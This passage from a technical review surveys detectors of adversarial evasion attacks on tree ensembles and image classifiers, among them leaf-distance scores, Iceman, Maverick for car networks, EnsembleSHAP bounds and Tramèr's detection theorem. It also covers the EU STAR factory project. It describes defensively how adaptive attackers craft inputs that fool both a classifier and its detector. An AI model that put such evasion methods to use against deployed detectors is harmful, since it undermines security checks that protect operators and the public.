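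The test also used a reduced version of ML-LOO. It took the standard deviation of the leave-one-out scores for the final probability, without the hidden layers (which trees don't have) or the regression fitted to attacked examples. It blanked a feature by setting it to zero, which in these rescaled data is the feature's lowest value in the data set. In the digit images, where ML-LOO did comparatively well, zero is usually black background, but in the housing data it might mean the smallest income in California. The results are good evidence against moving ML-LOO from images to tables unchanged, but they provide little evidence about TreeSHAP, because the test included no detector based on it.

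How well ambiguity and ML-LOO detected attacks again depended heavily on the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. On XGBoost, ambiguity had an AUC of 0.98 for the two attacks that barely cross the decision boundary, compared with 0.94 for the OC-score. For the two attacks that aim for a confident wrong answer, ambiguity fell to 0.63 and ML-LOO fell from 0.80 to 0.58, while the OC-score reached 0.97. Since ambiguity takes very little computation, an operator could run it alongside the OC-score.

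The OC-score took less than 0.2 milliseconds per input on six of the eight data sets. If no tree has more than 256 leaves, each leaf number fits in one byte, and the processor can compare 32 stored examples at once. The time grows with the number of trees and stored examples. Keeping a tenth of the examples cut the time by 97% on the largest data set and hardly affected detection. In Tolay's timings, TreeSHAP was not much slower than the OC-score for XGBoost, but it took 140 milliseconds per record for a random forest. That gap is too large for differences in machines and models to explain.

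### Hardening the trees instead

The operator could also make the trees themselves harder to fool. GROOT does this but is less accurate. In the 2022 experiments, its accuracy was 0.80 on web spam and 0.69 on particle physics data, against 0.99 and 0.85 for XGBoost. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, who devised the closest-input attack above, had more success with a form of adversarial training in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015). Boosted trees are built in rounds, and they added new attacked examples in every round. On handwritten digits, this hardened the model without loss of accuracy.

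Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2024), in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, report the opposite. They used a verification tool to compare tree models before and after adversarial training, and found the models easier to attack afterwards. They give no figures for this. The two findings may be compatible if Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani trained on a fixed batch of attacks instead of regenerating them. Either way, an operator who retrains a tree ensemble should run new attacks against it before deploying it.

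### Mapping the weak spots in advance

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's own detector, Iceman, searches for the weak spots before the classifier goes into service. The verification tool, VoTE, examines all inputs within a given budget of a known record and reports where the classifier gives the wrong answer. Suppose the tool examines a flood with a duration of 0.50 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and a budget of 0.01, and the classifier calls it benign from 0.504 upwards. The interval from 0.504 to 0.51 is then a counterexample region. Iceman repeats this for the training and validation records and stores the intervals for each feature. In service, it flags a new record that lies in or near them, giving more weight to features that matter more to the classifier. (The printed distance formula adds up the weights of the features *inside* the intervals, so it measures closeness, presumably by mistake.)

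Storing the intervals feature by feature makes the check fast but loses information. A record can match the duration from one region and the packet size from another without lying in either. This could cause false alarms on ordinary records.

Iceman then combines the flag with the classifier's answer to sort the alarms.

| Classifier's answer | Flagged as altered? | Label | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
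| Malicious | No | Likely real attack | High |
| Benign | Yes | Likely disguised attack | High |
| Malicious | Yes | Likely false alarm | Lower |
| Benign | No | Likely harmless | No alert |

The third row is meant for intruders who alter harmless traffic to overwhelm security staff with alarms. But if Iceman wrongly flags a genuine intrusion, that intrusion moves down the queue.

The tests covered two sets of network traffic and two sets of messages from car networks. The table gives the share of records with the correct final verdict, malicious or benign.

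| Data | GROOT | OC-score | Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS, network floods | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CICIoT2023, connected devices | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 2010 Hyundai | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2019 Ford | 0.74 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Iceman was also 5 to 115 times faster than the OC-score, after a one-off preparation of 33 to 155 minutes. However, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani ran the OC-score with every stored example and with two-byte leaf numbers, which Devos and colleagues say takes about twice as long. Storing fewer examples would narrow the gap.

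The detection results probably overstate Iceman's performance too. VoTE helped to generate both the regions and the test attacks, apparently with the same budgets, so the regions roughly matched where the attacks would fall. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also tuned the thresholds of both detectors to get the best results in these experiments, which an operator can't do for attacks that haven't happened yet. The budgets were also very small. The budget for the Hyundai was only 0.00015 of a feature's range, while the smallest possible change to a byte with 256 values is about 0.004 of its range. If the features were single bytes, no device could have sent those altered messages.

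The reduction in false alarms needs similar caution. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani report that Iceman cut them from 7,552, 11,520 and 10,800 to zero on the first three data sets. Without attacks, though, the classifiers for floods and for the Hyundai raised practically no false alarms, so the attacks must have caused nearly all the false alarms from those two classifiers. The zeros also can't cover all benign traffic, because Iceman's false positive rate on the Hyundai data was 2%, or about 400 benign records in a test of that size. The result shows that Iceman removed alarms an attacker had provoked, but it doesn't show a reduction in the everyday false alarms that cause alert fatigue among security staff.

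### Fast enough for a car

A car's electronic units, such as those for the brakes and steering, exchange messages over a shared network called CAN (controller area network), which has no built-in security. A fast CAN network can carry 8,929 messages a second, which leaves 112 microseconds to check each one. In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) found that the OC-score was far too slow to meet this limit with an ensemble of 254 trees. Off-the-shelf programs for approximate search were quicker but raised too many false alarms.

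Their detector, Maverick, replaces the search with an autoencoder trained on the output configurations of correctly classified records. It flags a message when the autoencoder rebuilds the message's configuration badly. Leaf numbers are arbitrary labels, so rebuilding leaf 7 as leaf 80 is no worse than rebuilding it as leaf 8. The error measure therefore caps the difference in each tree at 1. For whole leaf numbers, the error is the number of differing trees divided by $\sqrt{M}$, which gives $3/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.34$ for the doctored flood in the five-tree example and 0.45 for the ordinary record.

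Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani call Maverick mathematically equivalent to the OC-score, but they prove only that this error measure ranks inputs as the OC-score does when both compare an input with its nearest stored configuration. The autoencoder produces its own reconstruction, which need not be the nearest stored configuration or even a valid configuration.

| Data | Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Time per message |
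|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Ford | OC-score | 100.0% | 0.0% | 6,299 µs |
| 2019 Ford | Maverick | 100.0% | 0.0% | 74 µs |
| 2021 Genesis | OC-score | 100.0% | 0.0% | 31,539 µs |
| 2021 Genesis | Maverick | 99.9% | 0.1% | 56 µs |

In practice, the autoencoder closely matched the search and met the time limit on both cars. It took 21 to 199 minutes to train and must be retrained whenever the classifier is.

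The OC-score's perfect result on the Ford is surprising, because a year earlier it got only 56% of verdicts right on the same data set. The earlier classifier was a random forest with 25 trees instead of 254, and the attacks were different. Devos and colleagues expect the method to work for "sufficiently large models", which is consistent with the improvement, but the OC-score also did well on CICIoT2023 with 25 trees. Until somebody varies the number of trees and the attack separately, an operator can't assume that a result for one ensemble holds for another trained on the same data.

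In *Adversarial evasion attacks detection for tree-based ensembles*, Braun, Cohen and Rokach (2025) also use the structure of the trees, from which they learn a new representation of each input. They report significantly better detection than earlier methods.

### Ten attacks among 10,000 inputs

Most of these tests contained as many attacked inputs as normal ones. In service, attacks are usually rare, so a larger share of alarms are false at the same detection rates. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are attacks, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90%.

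| | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 0.90 × 10 = 9 | 0.90 × 10 = 9 |
| Normal inputs flagged | 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500 | 0.001 × 9,990 ≈ 10 |
| All alarms | about 509 | about 19 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.8% | 47% |

Both detectors miss one attack a day, but staff check about 57 alarms for every real one with the first detector and about two with the second. At five minutes per alarm, this takes 42 hours of work a day with the first and a little over an hour and a half with the second. In a test with equal numbers of attacked and normal inputs, 95% of the first detector's alarms would have been real.

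In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs are attacks, $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends much more on $f$ than on $t$. At a 5% false positive rate, catching all ten attacks instead of nine would raise that share only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For at least half of the alarms to be real, $f$ must be no higher than $\pi t/(1-\pi)$, which is about 0.09% here.

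Both groups tested whether rarer attacks hurt detection. In 2022, Devos and colleagues tested up to ten normal inputs per attack and found that the AUC stayed stable. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani varied the attack share from 0 to 10% and got consistent results. This is expected, since neither the AUC nor the two rates depend on how common attacks are, but the share of alarms that are real does depend on it. With ten normal inputs per attack, 64% of the alarms from the detector with a 5% false positive rate would be real, compared with 1.8% at the example's ratio of 999 to one.

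Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. One of Devos and colleagues' test sets has 2,000 normal inputs, so a rate of 0.1% means two false positives, and chance could double that number or bring it to zero. Their published results give the AUC but no detection rate at a threshold that strict, and the 2022 paper concedes that choosing the threshold may be difficult in practice.

Even a 0.1% false positive rate is too high for a car. On a fully loaded fast network, it means about nine false alarms a second. To have only one an hour, Maverick would need a rate of about 3 in 100 million. AUTOSAR, a partnership that sets standards for automotive software, provides for filters that pass only events meeting certain criteria from the detector to the manufacturer's security centre. A filter might require several flagged messages in a row. This would remove isolated errors, but CAN messages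 repeat constantly, so a detector that flags a harmless message once may well flag it again.

### What a reviewer can do with an alarm

A leaf distance measures how unusual an input is but doesn't show why. Suppose Maverick or the OC-score finds that a record differs from the nearest normal pattern in 61 of 254 trees. A reviewer can use this count to rank the alarm against others, but not to decide what to investigate. An explanation score might show that the time between packets contributed most to the record's benign classification. The reviewer can then compare the timing with the device's log, which may reveal an intruder, a faulty clock or a recent software update.

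Leaf methods could offer some of this. The OC-score search finds the most similar training record, so a system could display it next to the flagged one. Maverick's second stage predicts what type of attack an altered message was before the attacker disguised it. It uses several small autoencoders, each trained on one attack type, and chooses the type whose autoencoder has the lowest error. The prediction was correct for 93% of the altered messages on the Ford and all of those on the Genesis. This helps with known attack types, but not with a broken sensor.

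Explanation scores can also mislead a reviewer. Tolay found that explanation scores for XGBoost can shift after a tiny, harmless change to a record. In some of the experiments in *FMMO* (2026), the opposite happened: the input data drifted and a separate drift detector detected it, but the five most important features and their average TreeSHAP values didn't change. Unchanged explanation scores are therefore weak evidence that the data haven't drifted.

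None of the detection studies discussed so far reports testing whether explanation scores help people handle alarms. Two studies of ordinary security alerts come closer to such a test. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives. They used four styles of explanation in turn, while the researchers measured accuracy, time, mental workload and trust. *ContextBuddy* (2025) compares analysts working alone with analysts who had AI support. The support included more than SHAP charts and advice on reading them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the charts.

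Neither study covers evasion attacks or compares explanation scores with a leaf distance. To measure the benefit of adding explanation scores, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same flagged records, one with leaf distances only and the other with both leaf distances and explanation scores. They could then record how quickly and how often each group correctly distinguishes attacks from faults and drift.

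## Attackers who know the detector: what can still be guaranteed

The detection rates reported so far come almost entirely from attacks that targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker targets both, looking for an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector scores as normal. In the three-feature traffic example, one doctored record passed the autoencoder by luck, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for such records on purpose. A detector that catches 99% of standard attacks may therefore catch very few adaptive ones.

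### What a fair test has to include

Detectors have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past ten published detectors, and many of the ten failed even against attackers who didn't know about them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then defeated thirteen newer defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the group concluded that nobody can automate such a test. A convincing evaluation therefore needs at least the following:

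- **An attack designed last.** Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require the tester to design the attack after the defence is complete. If the defender then changes the defence, the tester has to start again.
- **The worst result for each input.** If two attacks each get past a detector on 10% of images, but on different images, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 20%. Averaging the two attacks would hide this.
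- **Proof that the attack works.** Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, ask testers to aim at the detector's own score, check that every altered input stays within the budget, and report how often the attack fools the classifier. An attack that gets stuck makes any detector look strong, which is a particular risk with Shapley values because they are hard to differentiate.
- **Full settings.** Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask for every attack tried and its parameters, especially the number of steps. They also want independent re-evaluation, and count only one such paper for every ten that propose a defence.

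Neither Fidel and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues ran such a test.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying attacked inputs correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2022, proves that the two tasks are closely linked. He treats the classifier and its detector as one function $f$ that outputs either a class or a rejection. It is robust on an input $x$ with correct class $y$ at distance $\epsilon$ if

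$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \in \{y,\ \text{reject}\}\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \epsilon .$$

The first condition rules out a detector that simply rejects everything. Given such a function, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and resists every change up to $\epsilon/2$:

1. Run $f$ on the incoming input. If it outputs a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of the incoming one for an input that $f$ accepts, and return its class.

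Suppose a genuine sensor reading of 5.0 means "normal" and $f$ is robust there at distance 1, so $f$ labels each reading from 4.0 to 6.0 "normal" or rejects it. An attacker shifts the reading to 5.5, and $f$ rejects it. The new classifier then searches from 5.0 to 6.0 for a reading that $f$ accepts. It must find one, because $f$ accepts 5.0. Any accepted reading in that range is within 1 of the original, so its label must be "normal".

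The same argument proves the general case. The attacker moves the input by at most $\epsilon/2$ and the search moves it by at most another $\epsilon/2$, so the total stays within $\epsilon$, where $f$ makes no undetected mistakes. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if any point within $\epsilon/2$ gets a different class, so it also rejects genuine inputs near a class boundary and may lose accuracy on clean inputs.

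### Using the theorem as a plausibility check

The theorem allows a detector's claimed robustness to be compared with that of the best known classifiers at half the distance. Where a paper gives only error rates, Tramèr gets a lower bound on robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error from 100%. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a reported ordinary error of 5%, missed at most 19% of attacks and wrongly flagged up to 20% of clean images. These reported rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an $L_2$ distance of 4. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2.

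He checked 14 detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any in existence. The 14 include one based on attributions and the three older detectors that Yang and colleagues compared with ML-LOO.

| Detector | Data and distance $\epsilon$ | Claimed robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, $L_2$ = 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
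| KD+BU | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ = 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ = 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Attribution-based (Jha and colleagues, 2019) | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ = 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

The attribution-based detector is one of the two that pass, but only because its claim is modest. Most of the 14 papers tested fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. A claim to detect only PGD images generated with standard settings doesn't contradict the theorem.

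The check requires an attack budget and a pair of error rates. Sharma and colleagues give no budget, and Fidel and colleagues' main result is an AUC, so a reader can't apply the check to either paper.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detectors are impossible. For a neural network, the search in the second step is an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably, so the resulting classifier is impractical. Such slow classifiers may be much more robust than fast ones, but Tramèr doubts it because the present limit seems to be data, not computation. Adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, but do much worse on new ones. His best evidence comes from defences whose robustness is mathematically proven. One certified classifier has 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% at 8/255, almost exactly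 as the theorem suggests.

The distance must also satisfy the triangle inequality: a direct route is never longer than a detour. The usual measure of a pasted patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not meet this condition. The number of changed columns in a table does, so a detector robust to four changed columns implies a classifier robust to two. On small tables the search may be practical. A record with 20 columns and 50 possible values in each has about 457,000 neighbours that differ in at most two columns. A researcher could run the detector on all of them to test its claimed robustness directly.

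### Proving where the changes are

A mathematical guarantee covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove one for an explanation score against attackers who can change at most $T$ features and who change the prediction while trying to keep the explanation looking the same.

Their method works for a random subspace classifier. This classifier draws many random groups of $k$ features from the $d$ features of an input and masks the rest. A base model labels each group, and the class with the most votes wins. The EnsembleSHAP score of feature $i$ for the winning class $\hat y$ is

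$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\Pr\bigl(i \in z \ \text{ and } \ h(z) = \hat y\bigr),$$

where $z$ is a random group and $h(z)$ is its vote. Each group that votes for the winner thus divides its credit equally among its members. Suppose a payment has four features, the groups are all six pairs, and an attacker changes feature D.

| Group | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | fraud | fraud |
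| A, C | fraud | fraud |
| B, C | genuine | genuine |
| A, D | fraud | genuine |
| B, D | fraud | genuine |
| C, D | fraud | genuine |

The groups had voted five to one for "fraud" and now vote four to two for "genuine". Feature D now belongs to three of the four groups that vote "genuine" and scores 3/12 = 0.25. B and C score 0.17 each, and A scores 0.08. The attacker could change votes only in groups that contain D, so winning the vote raised D's score.

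Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the winner's share of the vote, and they rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values of that share. But they aren't Shapley values, because a feature with no influence usually gets a score near the average instead of zero.

### Reading the bound with numbers

The operator looks at the $e$ features with the highest scores. Let $C(x,x')$ be the set of features that the attacker changed and $E(x')$ the top $e$ features of the altered input. The certified detection size is the smallest overlap that any successful attack can achieve:

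$$\mathcal{D}(x,T) = \min_{x'} \bigl|\,C(x,x') \cap E(x')\,\bigr| ,$$

where $x'$ ranges over the inputs with at most $T$ changed features and a different prediction. Wang and Jia prove a lower bound on this number that a computer can calculate.

In one example, a classifier has 100 features and two classes, groups of 5 features vote on the class, and the five highest feature scores are listed. For one fraudulent payment, 52% of the groups vote "fraud" and 48% vote "genuine". Among the groups that contain a given feature, between 43% and 53% vote "genuine", depending on the feature. The feature's score for "genuine" is this share divided by 100.

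An attacker who changes one feature must move at least 2% of all groups to "genuine". Only 5% of all groups contain that feature, so the attacker must move at least 40% of those groups. Even if 43% of them were labelled "genuine" at the start, at least 83% are afterwards. An unchanged feature has only about 4% of its groups in common with the changed one, so the percentage of its groups labelled "genuine" can rise from 53% to at most 57%. The changed feature must therefore come first in the list.

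With three changed features, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the vote was 56% to 44% and the shares ran from 39% to 49%. The attacker must now move 6% of all groups, which raises the three shares by at least 40 points on average. At least one share therefore reaches 79%, while no unchanged feature can exceed 61%, so the list must contain at least one of the three changed features. The bound can't guarantee a second, because it allows one changed feature to account for most of the increase.

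In practice the classifier samples its groups, so Wang and Jia use estimates with error margins, and their guarantee holds with 99% confidence. They treated each image patch as a feature and listed the top 5%. The table gives the average share of changed patches that is guaranteed to appear in the list.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | 1 changed patch | 3 changed patches | 5 changed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
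| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

Some of these percentages may come from images that no attack of that size could affect. Each group kept 5% of the patches, so one changed patch can alter at most 5% of the votes. If the winning class leads by more than 10 percentage points, changing one patch can't overturn the result. For five patches, the lead must exceed about 45 points. Wang and Jia average over their test images and don't mention excluding such images.

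On text, EnsembleSHAP identified the words changed by an attack about as well as ordinary Shapley values computed for the base model. After an attack that replaced words in film reviews, the ten words with the highest EnsembleSHAP scores included 29% of the changed words on average, against 24% for Shapley values. (The attack changed about 14 words per review, so a perfect list of ten would have included roughly 70%.) On news articles the two methods were practically equal, and on short sentences Shapley values did slightly better. The main advantages of EnsembleSHAP are therefore the proof and the shorter computing time.

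Once the votes exist, computing the scores takes 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per text, and computing the bound takes 0.19 to 0.36 seconds. Collecting the votes took 1,000 runs of the base model for an ordinary text prediction and 10,000 for the guarantees. Explaining the same ensemble with standard SHAP methods could take a million runs. Accuracy is also lower, at 72% on CIFAR-10 compared with 93% for the ordinary network that Fidel and colleagues used.

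### A list of suspects, not an alarm

The guarantee applies only if an attack has already changed the prediction, and it can't be used to tell whether one has. Every input, genuine or attacked, has five top-ranked features, and the list doesn't show whether a feature was altered or is simply important. An operator still needs a detector or outside evidence to identify an attack. The list then narrows the search, for example to five of a machine's 100 sensors.

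The bound also depends on the votes for the *original* input, which an operator doesn't have when an altered one arrives. The operator can therefore compute the list for the altered input but not its guarantee. An average from earlier test data can indicate how reliable such lists usually are. The proof also assumes that the attacker changed exactly $T$ features, but an attacker who needs to change only one leaves only one to find.

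The limit on how many features can change fits an attacker who controls a few sensors or pastes a small patch onto an image. It doesn't cover attacks such as FGSM, which change every feature slightly.

### Training a detector against its own attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far test their detector with attacks aimed directly at it, but they offer no proof. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, called the verifier, to recover the correct class of attacked images. If the classifier predicts "cat" and the verifier's probability for "cat" is below the threshold for that class, the system rejects the image. Each class's threshold lets through about 95% of clean images.

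During training, each attacked image must fool the classifier and make detection harder for the current verifier. The method also pushes the image's activations inside the network toward the target class's signature, which records the typical values of up to 256 neurons for that class. The signature contains no Shapley values, and the system doesn't use it after training.

The table gives the share of successful attacks that the detectors accepted, so lower is better. Each detector faced attacks designed against it. The last column gives the best result among four older detectors, based on confidence, energy (a score computed from all the class outputs), Mahalanobis distance and neuron activations.

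| Data | Verifier, PGD ($L_\infty$) | Verifier, Carlini-Wagner type ($L_2$) | Best older detector, PGD ($L_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% | 98% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57% | 95% | 97% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51% | 38% | 99.7% |

The verifier is an improvement, but it still accepts more than half of the PGD attacks. It was trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks, and on two of the three data sets it accepts nearly all of the $L_2$ attacks. All of these attacks target a preselected wrong class, and an attacker who would settle for any wrong class may succeed more often.

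The improvement comes from including adaptive attacks in the training, not from the signatures in the paper's title. Removing those attacks lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.01. Without the signatures, the verifier accepted fewer PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 (51% instead of 57%), though its accuracy on clean images was lower. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier whose disagreement is used to flag attacks, which fits Tramèr's argument that robust detection and robust classification are closely related.

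The verifier's results are much less impressive than those of many earlier detectors, but they are more believable, and they also pass Tramèr's plausibility check. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's error is 7%, the false positive rate is 5.6% and the share of accepted attacks is 57.2%, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at a distance of 8/255. This is well below the 79% that Tramèr lists for the best classifier at 4/255.

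### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs that differ from the training data, such as a photograph of an animal the classifier has never seen, so an operator might hope they would also catch attacks. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 such detectors that an operator can add to a trained classifier. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the test was easier for the detectors than an adaptive one.

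Against PGD on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUC below 0.06 because they scored attacked images as more typical than genuine ones. Reversing the rule wouldn't solve the problem, since the same detector can respond differently to another attack. SCALE, one of the newest detectors in the test, had an AUC of 0.002 for PGD but 0.66 for FGSM, so a reversed version would do worse than guessing on FGSM.

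A detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached 0.9995 for PGD in the same test, but only 0.53 for FGSM and 0.49 for DeepFool. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed PGD directly at a simplified version of such a detector on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.006. The networks and images differ, but a near-perfect score against an attacker who ignores the detector is no evidence that it will catch an attacker who targets it.

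Lorenz and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM heatmaps, which show the image regions that contribute most to a prediction, before and after each attack. Attacks often changed the heatmaps, but DeepFool left them very similar for many images. An attack can therefore change the prediction without changing this kind of explanation much, even if the attacker doesn't try to preserve it.

### Hiding the scores and varying the model

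*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) shows, for models used in electricity networks, that published explanations can help attackers by revealing which features to change. The obvious response is to show explanation scores only to the staff who review alarms. An outside user would then see the classifier's answer, but not the scores, the threshold or the distance from it.

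Keeping explanations secret makes adaptive attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Most of the transfer attacks that Itzhakev and colleagues tested used SHAP scores from the attacker's own model and didn't need the target's. Secrecy is hard to maintain where the law requires transparency. Sánchez Collado points out that under the EU's AI Act, explanations of high-risk systems may reach external auditors and system integrators. An operator can still give an auditor explanations of selected past decisions without offering a service that explains any input on request.

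Defenders can also vary the model over time, which security engineers call a moving target defence. An attack prepared against one version of the classifier may fail against the next if the two rely on different features. In Sánchez Collado's experiments with intrusion detectors, spreading importance over more features and removing fragile correlations improved robustness with little extra overhead.

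An operator who rotates five classifiers also has to calibrate five detectors, and a badly calibrated one could give staff too many false alarms to handle. The models must also differ enough to stop transfer attacks, which retraining on the same data may not achieve. A fair test would let the attacker know the whole set of models and look for an input that gets past most of them. Choosing among the models at random doesn't avoid Tramèr's result, which he notes extends to randomised detectors.

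## A manufacturing project: from a flagged input to a risk decision

When a detector flags the photograph of a part on a production line, someone has to decide what to do with the part, and perhaps whether to trust the camera. STAR, a European research project on trustworthy AI in factories, planned a chain of tools for this, from explanations of single predictions to a risk estimate and a response. The project ran from January 2021 to December 2023 on a budget of about €6 million, according to *H2020 STAR*, a presentation by its technical coordinator (Soldatos, 2023). Its partners included Philips, which makes shavers and soothers at Drachten in the Netherlands, and IBER-OLEFF, a Portuguese maker of plastic car parts. The partners attacked classifiers that inspect real products and measured the damage, but their main published accounts don't report testing explanation scores as an attack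 detector.

### The planned chain

*STARdom* (Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version of the architecture. One module explains each prediction to the user, and another collects the user's opinion of the explanation. Rožanec and colleagues expected this feedback to help detect evasion and poisoning attacks, presumably because a person who knows the product may notice when an explanation makes no sense. A person would then do the checking that a threshold or a second model does in the detectors discussed so far.

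The group built only part of this. They used LIME to explain forecasts of customer demand. LIME alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions to find which features matter. A version of the forecasting models was in production, but the explanation and feedback tools were not.

Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications*, added a security layer. It contains a repository that links known attacks and weaknesses to countermeasures, and a policy manager that applies the chosen countermeasures. An entry might link "altered inspection images" to "compress the image before classifying it" and "send the part to an operator". In this version, the explanation module provides explanations to users and to a module that recommends decisions, and its description no longer lists attack detection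 among its tasks. They tried the architecture on demand forecasting, quality inspection and predicting workers' movements near robots. They note that they built the components separately and did not deploy them in production. None of the three trials involved an attack.

By 2023 the project also had a risk engine, OLISTIC. Soldatos describes it as a graph that maps the production environment and shows the risks arising from security weaknesses and abnormal events. The policy manager let users write their own rules and checked them against incoming information in real time. A plant could write a rule such as "if the detector flags an image of a soother, hold the part", and a milder rule for a decorative cap. Neither the presentation nor the architecture papers give a formula for turning a detector's flag into a risk estimate.

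### Whether explanation scores detected attacks

Detecting adversarial examples with explainable AI was one of STAR's stated goals. *Trusted IIoT & AI Technologies for the Future of Manufacturing* (Soldatos, 2022) presents it as a goal, without results. The closest reported result is in the project's final report, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published by CORDIS, the EU's service for research results. It mentions research showing that "LIME-masked images" are robust against evasion attacks. This probably means hiding the parts of an image that LIME scores as unimportant, so that an attack has fewer pixels to work with. The report gives no numbers, and this robustness doesn't provide detection, because the classifier can label a masked image correctly without alerting the operator that somebody tampered with it.

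The final report also describes the project's technologies as integrated and deployed across three pilots, which goes further than the 2022 paper. It doesn't specify which security tools ran in which pilot. CORDIS's *People-first approach helps build trust in manufacturing AI* gives more detail on what each pilot tried:

- At Philips, the inspection system asked a person for help when it was uncertain, which made the process more efficient.
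- At IBER-OLEFF, the pilot carried the name "AI security", but the reported benefit is that explanations helped operators understand how automation can make the line for car air vents more flexible.
- At the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, robots learned to move safely around people, and the team observed no collisions.

None of these accounts includes a detection rate, a false positive rate or the outcome of an attack. The architecture papers, final report and pilot accounts suggest that using explanation scores to raise attack alarms remained a plan. STAR's partners produced more than 40 publications, however, so a test of the scores may exist elsewhere. A later EU project, NICS's *AIAS*, which runs until the end of 2027, also aims to combine explainable AI with defences against adversarial attacks, this time for small and medium-sized companies.

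STAR tested whether explanations help people inspect parts. In the 2022 architecture paper, Rožanec and colleagues showed inspectors images of printed shaver logos with one of three kinds of hint: a Grad-CAM heatmap, a map of anomalies from a separate detector, or the most similar labelled image. Inspectors did best with the similar image and less well with heatmaps, the hint closest to an explanation score. They took 30% longer with the similar image, but their precision tripled and they missed over 80% fewer defects. Only a few people took part, and the defects were printing errors rather than attacks. Still, the result favours showing the nearest known example beside a flagged input, which leaf-based detectors could supply for tree ensembles.

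### Attacks on the inspection of soothers

In the scenario for STAR's attack testbed, an intruder exploits a weakness in the inspection camera and alters its images so that the classifier passes defective products. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning for Visual Inspection* (2023) describes tests on photographs of the upper part of a soother, where a missed defect could harm a baby. Without an attack, the classifier was 93% to 98% accurate.

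The partners paired each of four attacks with each of five defences. Three of the defences clean the image before classification. Feature squeezing reduces the number of distinct colour values, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and spatial smoothing blends neighbouring pixels. The fourth defence, total variation minimization, rebuilds the image with less noise, and the fifth is adversarial training.

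| Attack | Accuracy without a defence | With squeezing, JPEG or smoothing | With total variation minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | below 30% | 98% | failed |
| FGSM | below 30% | failed | failed |
| PGD | below 30% | failed | failed |
| NewtonFool | 84% | – | – |

DeepFool moves an image just past the class boundary, so a little blurring or compression can push it back. FGSM and PGD usually make larger changes, which is probably why their changes survived the cleaning.

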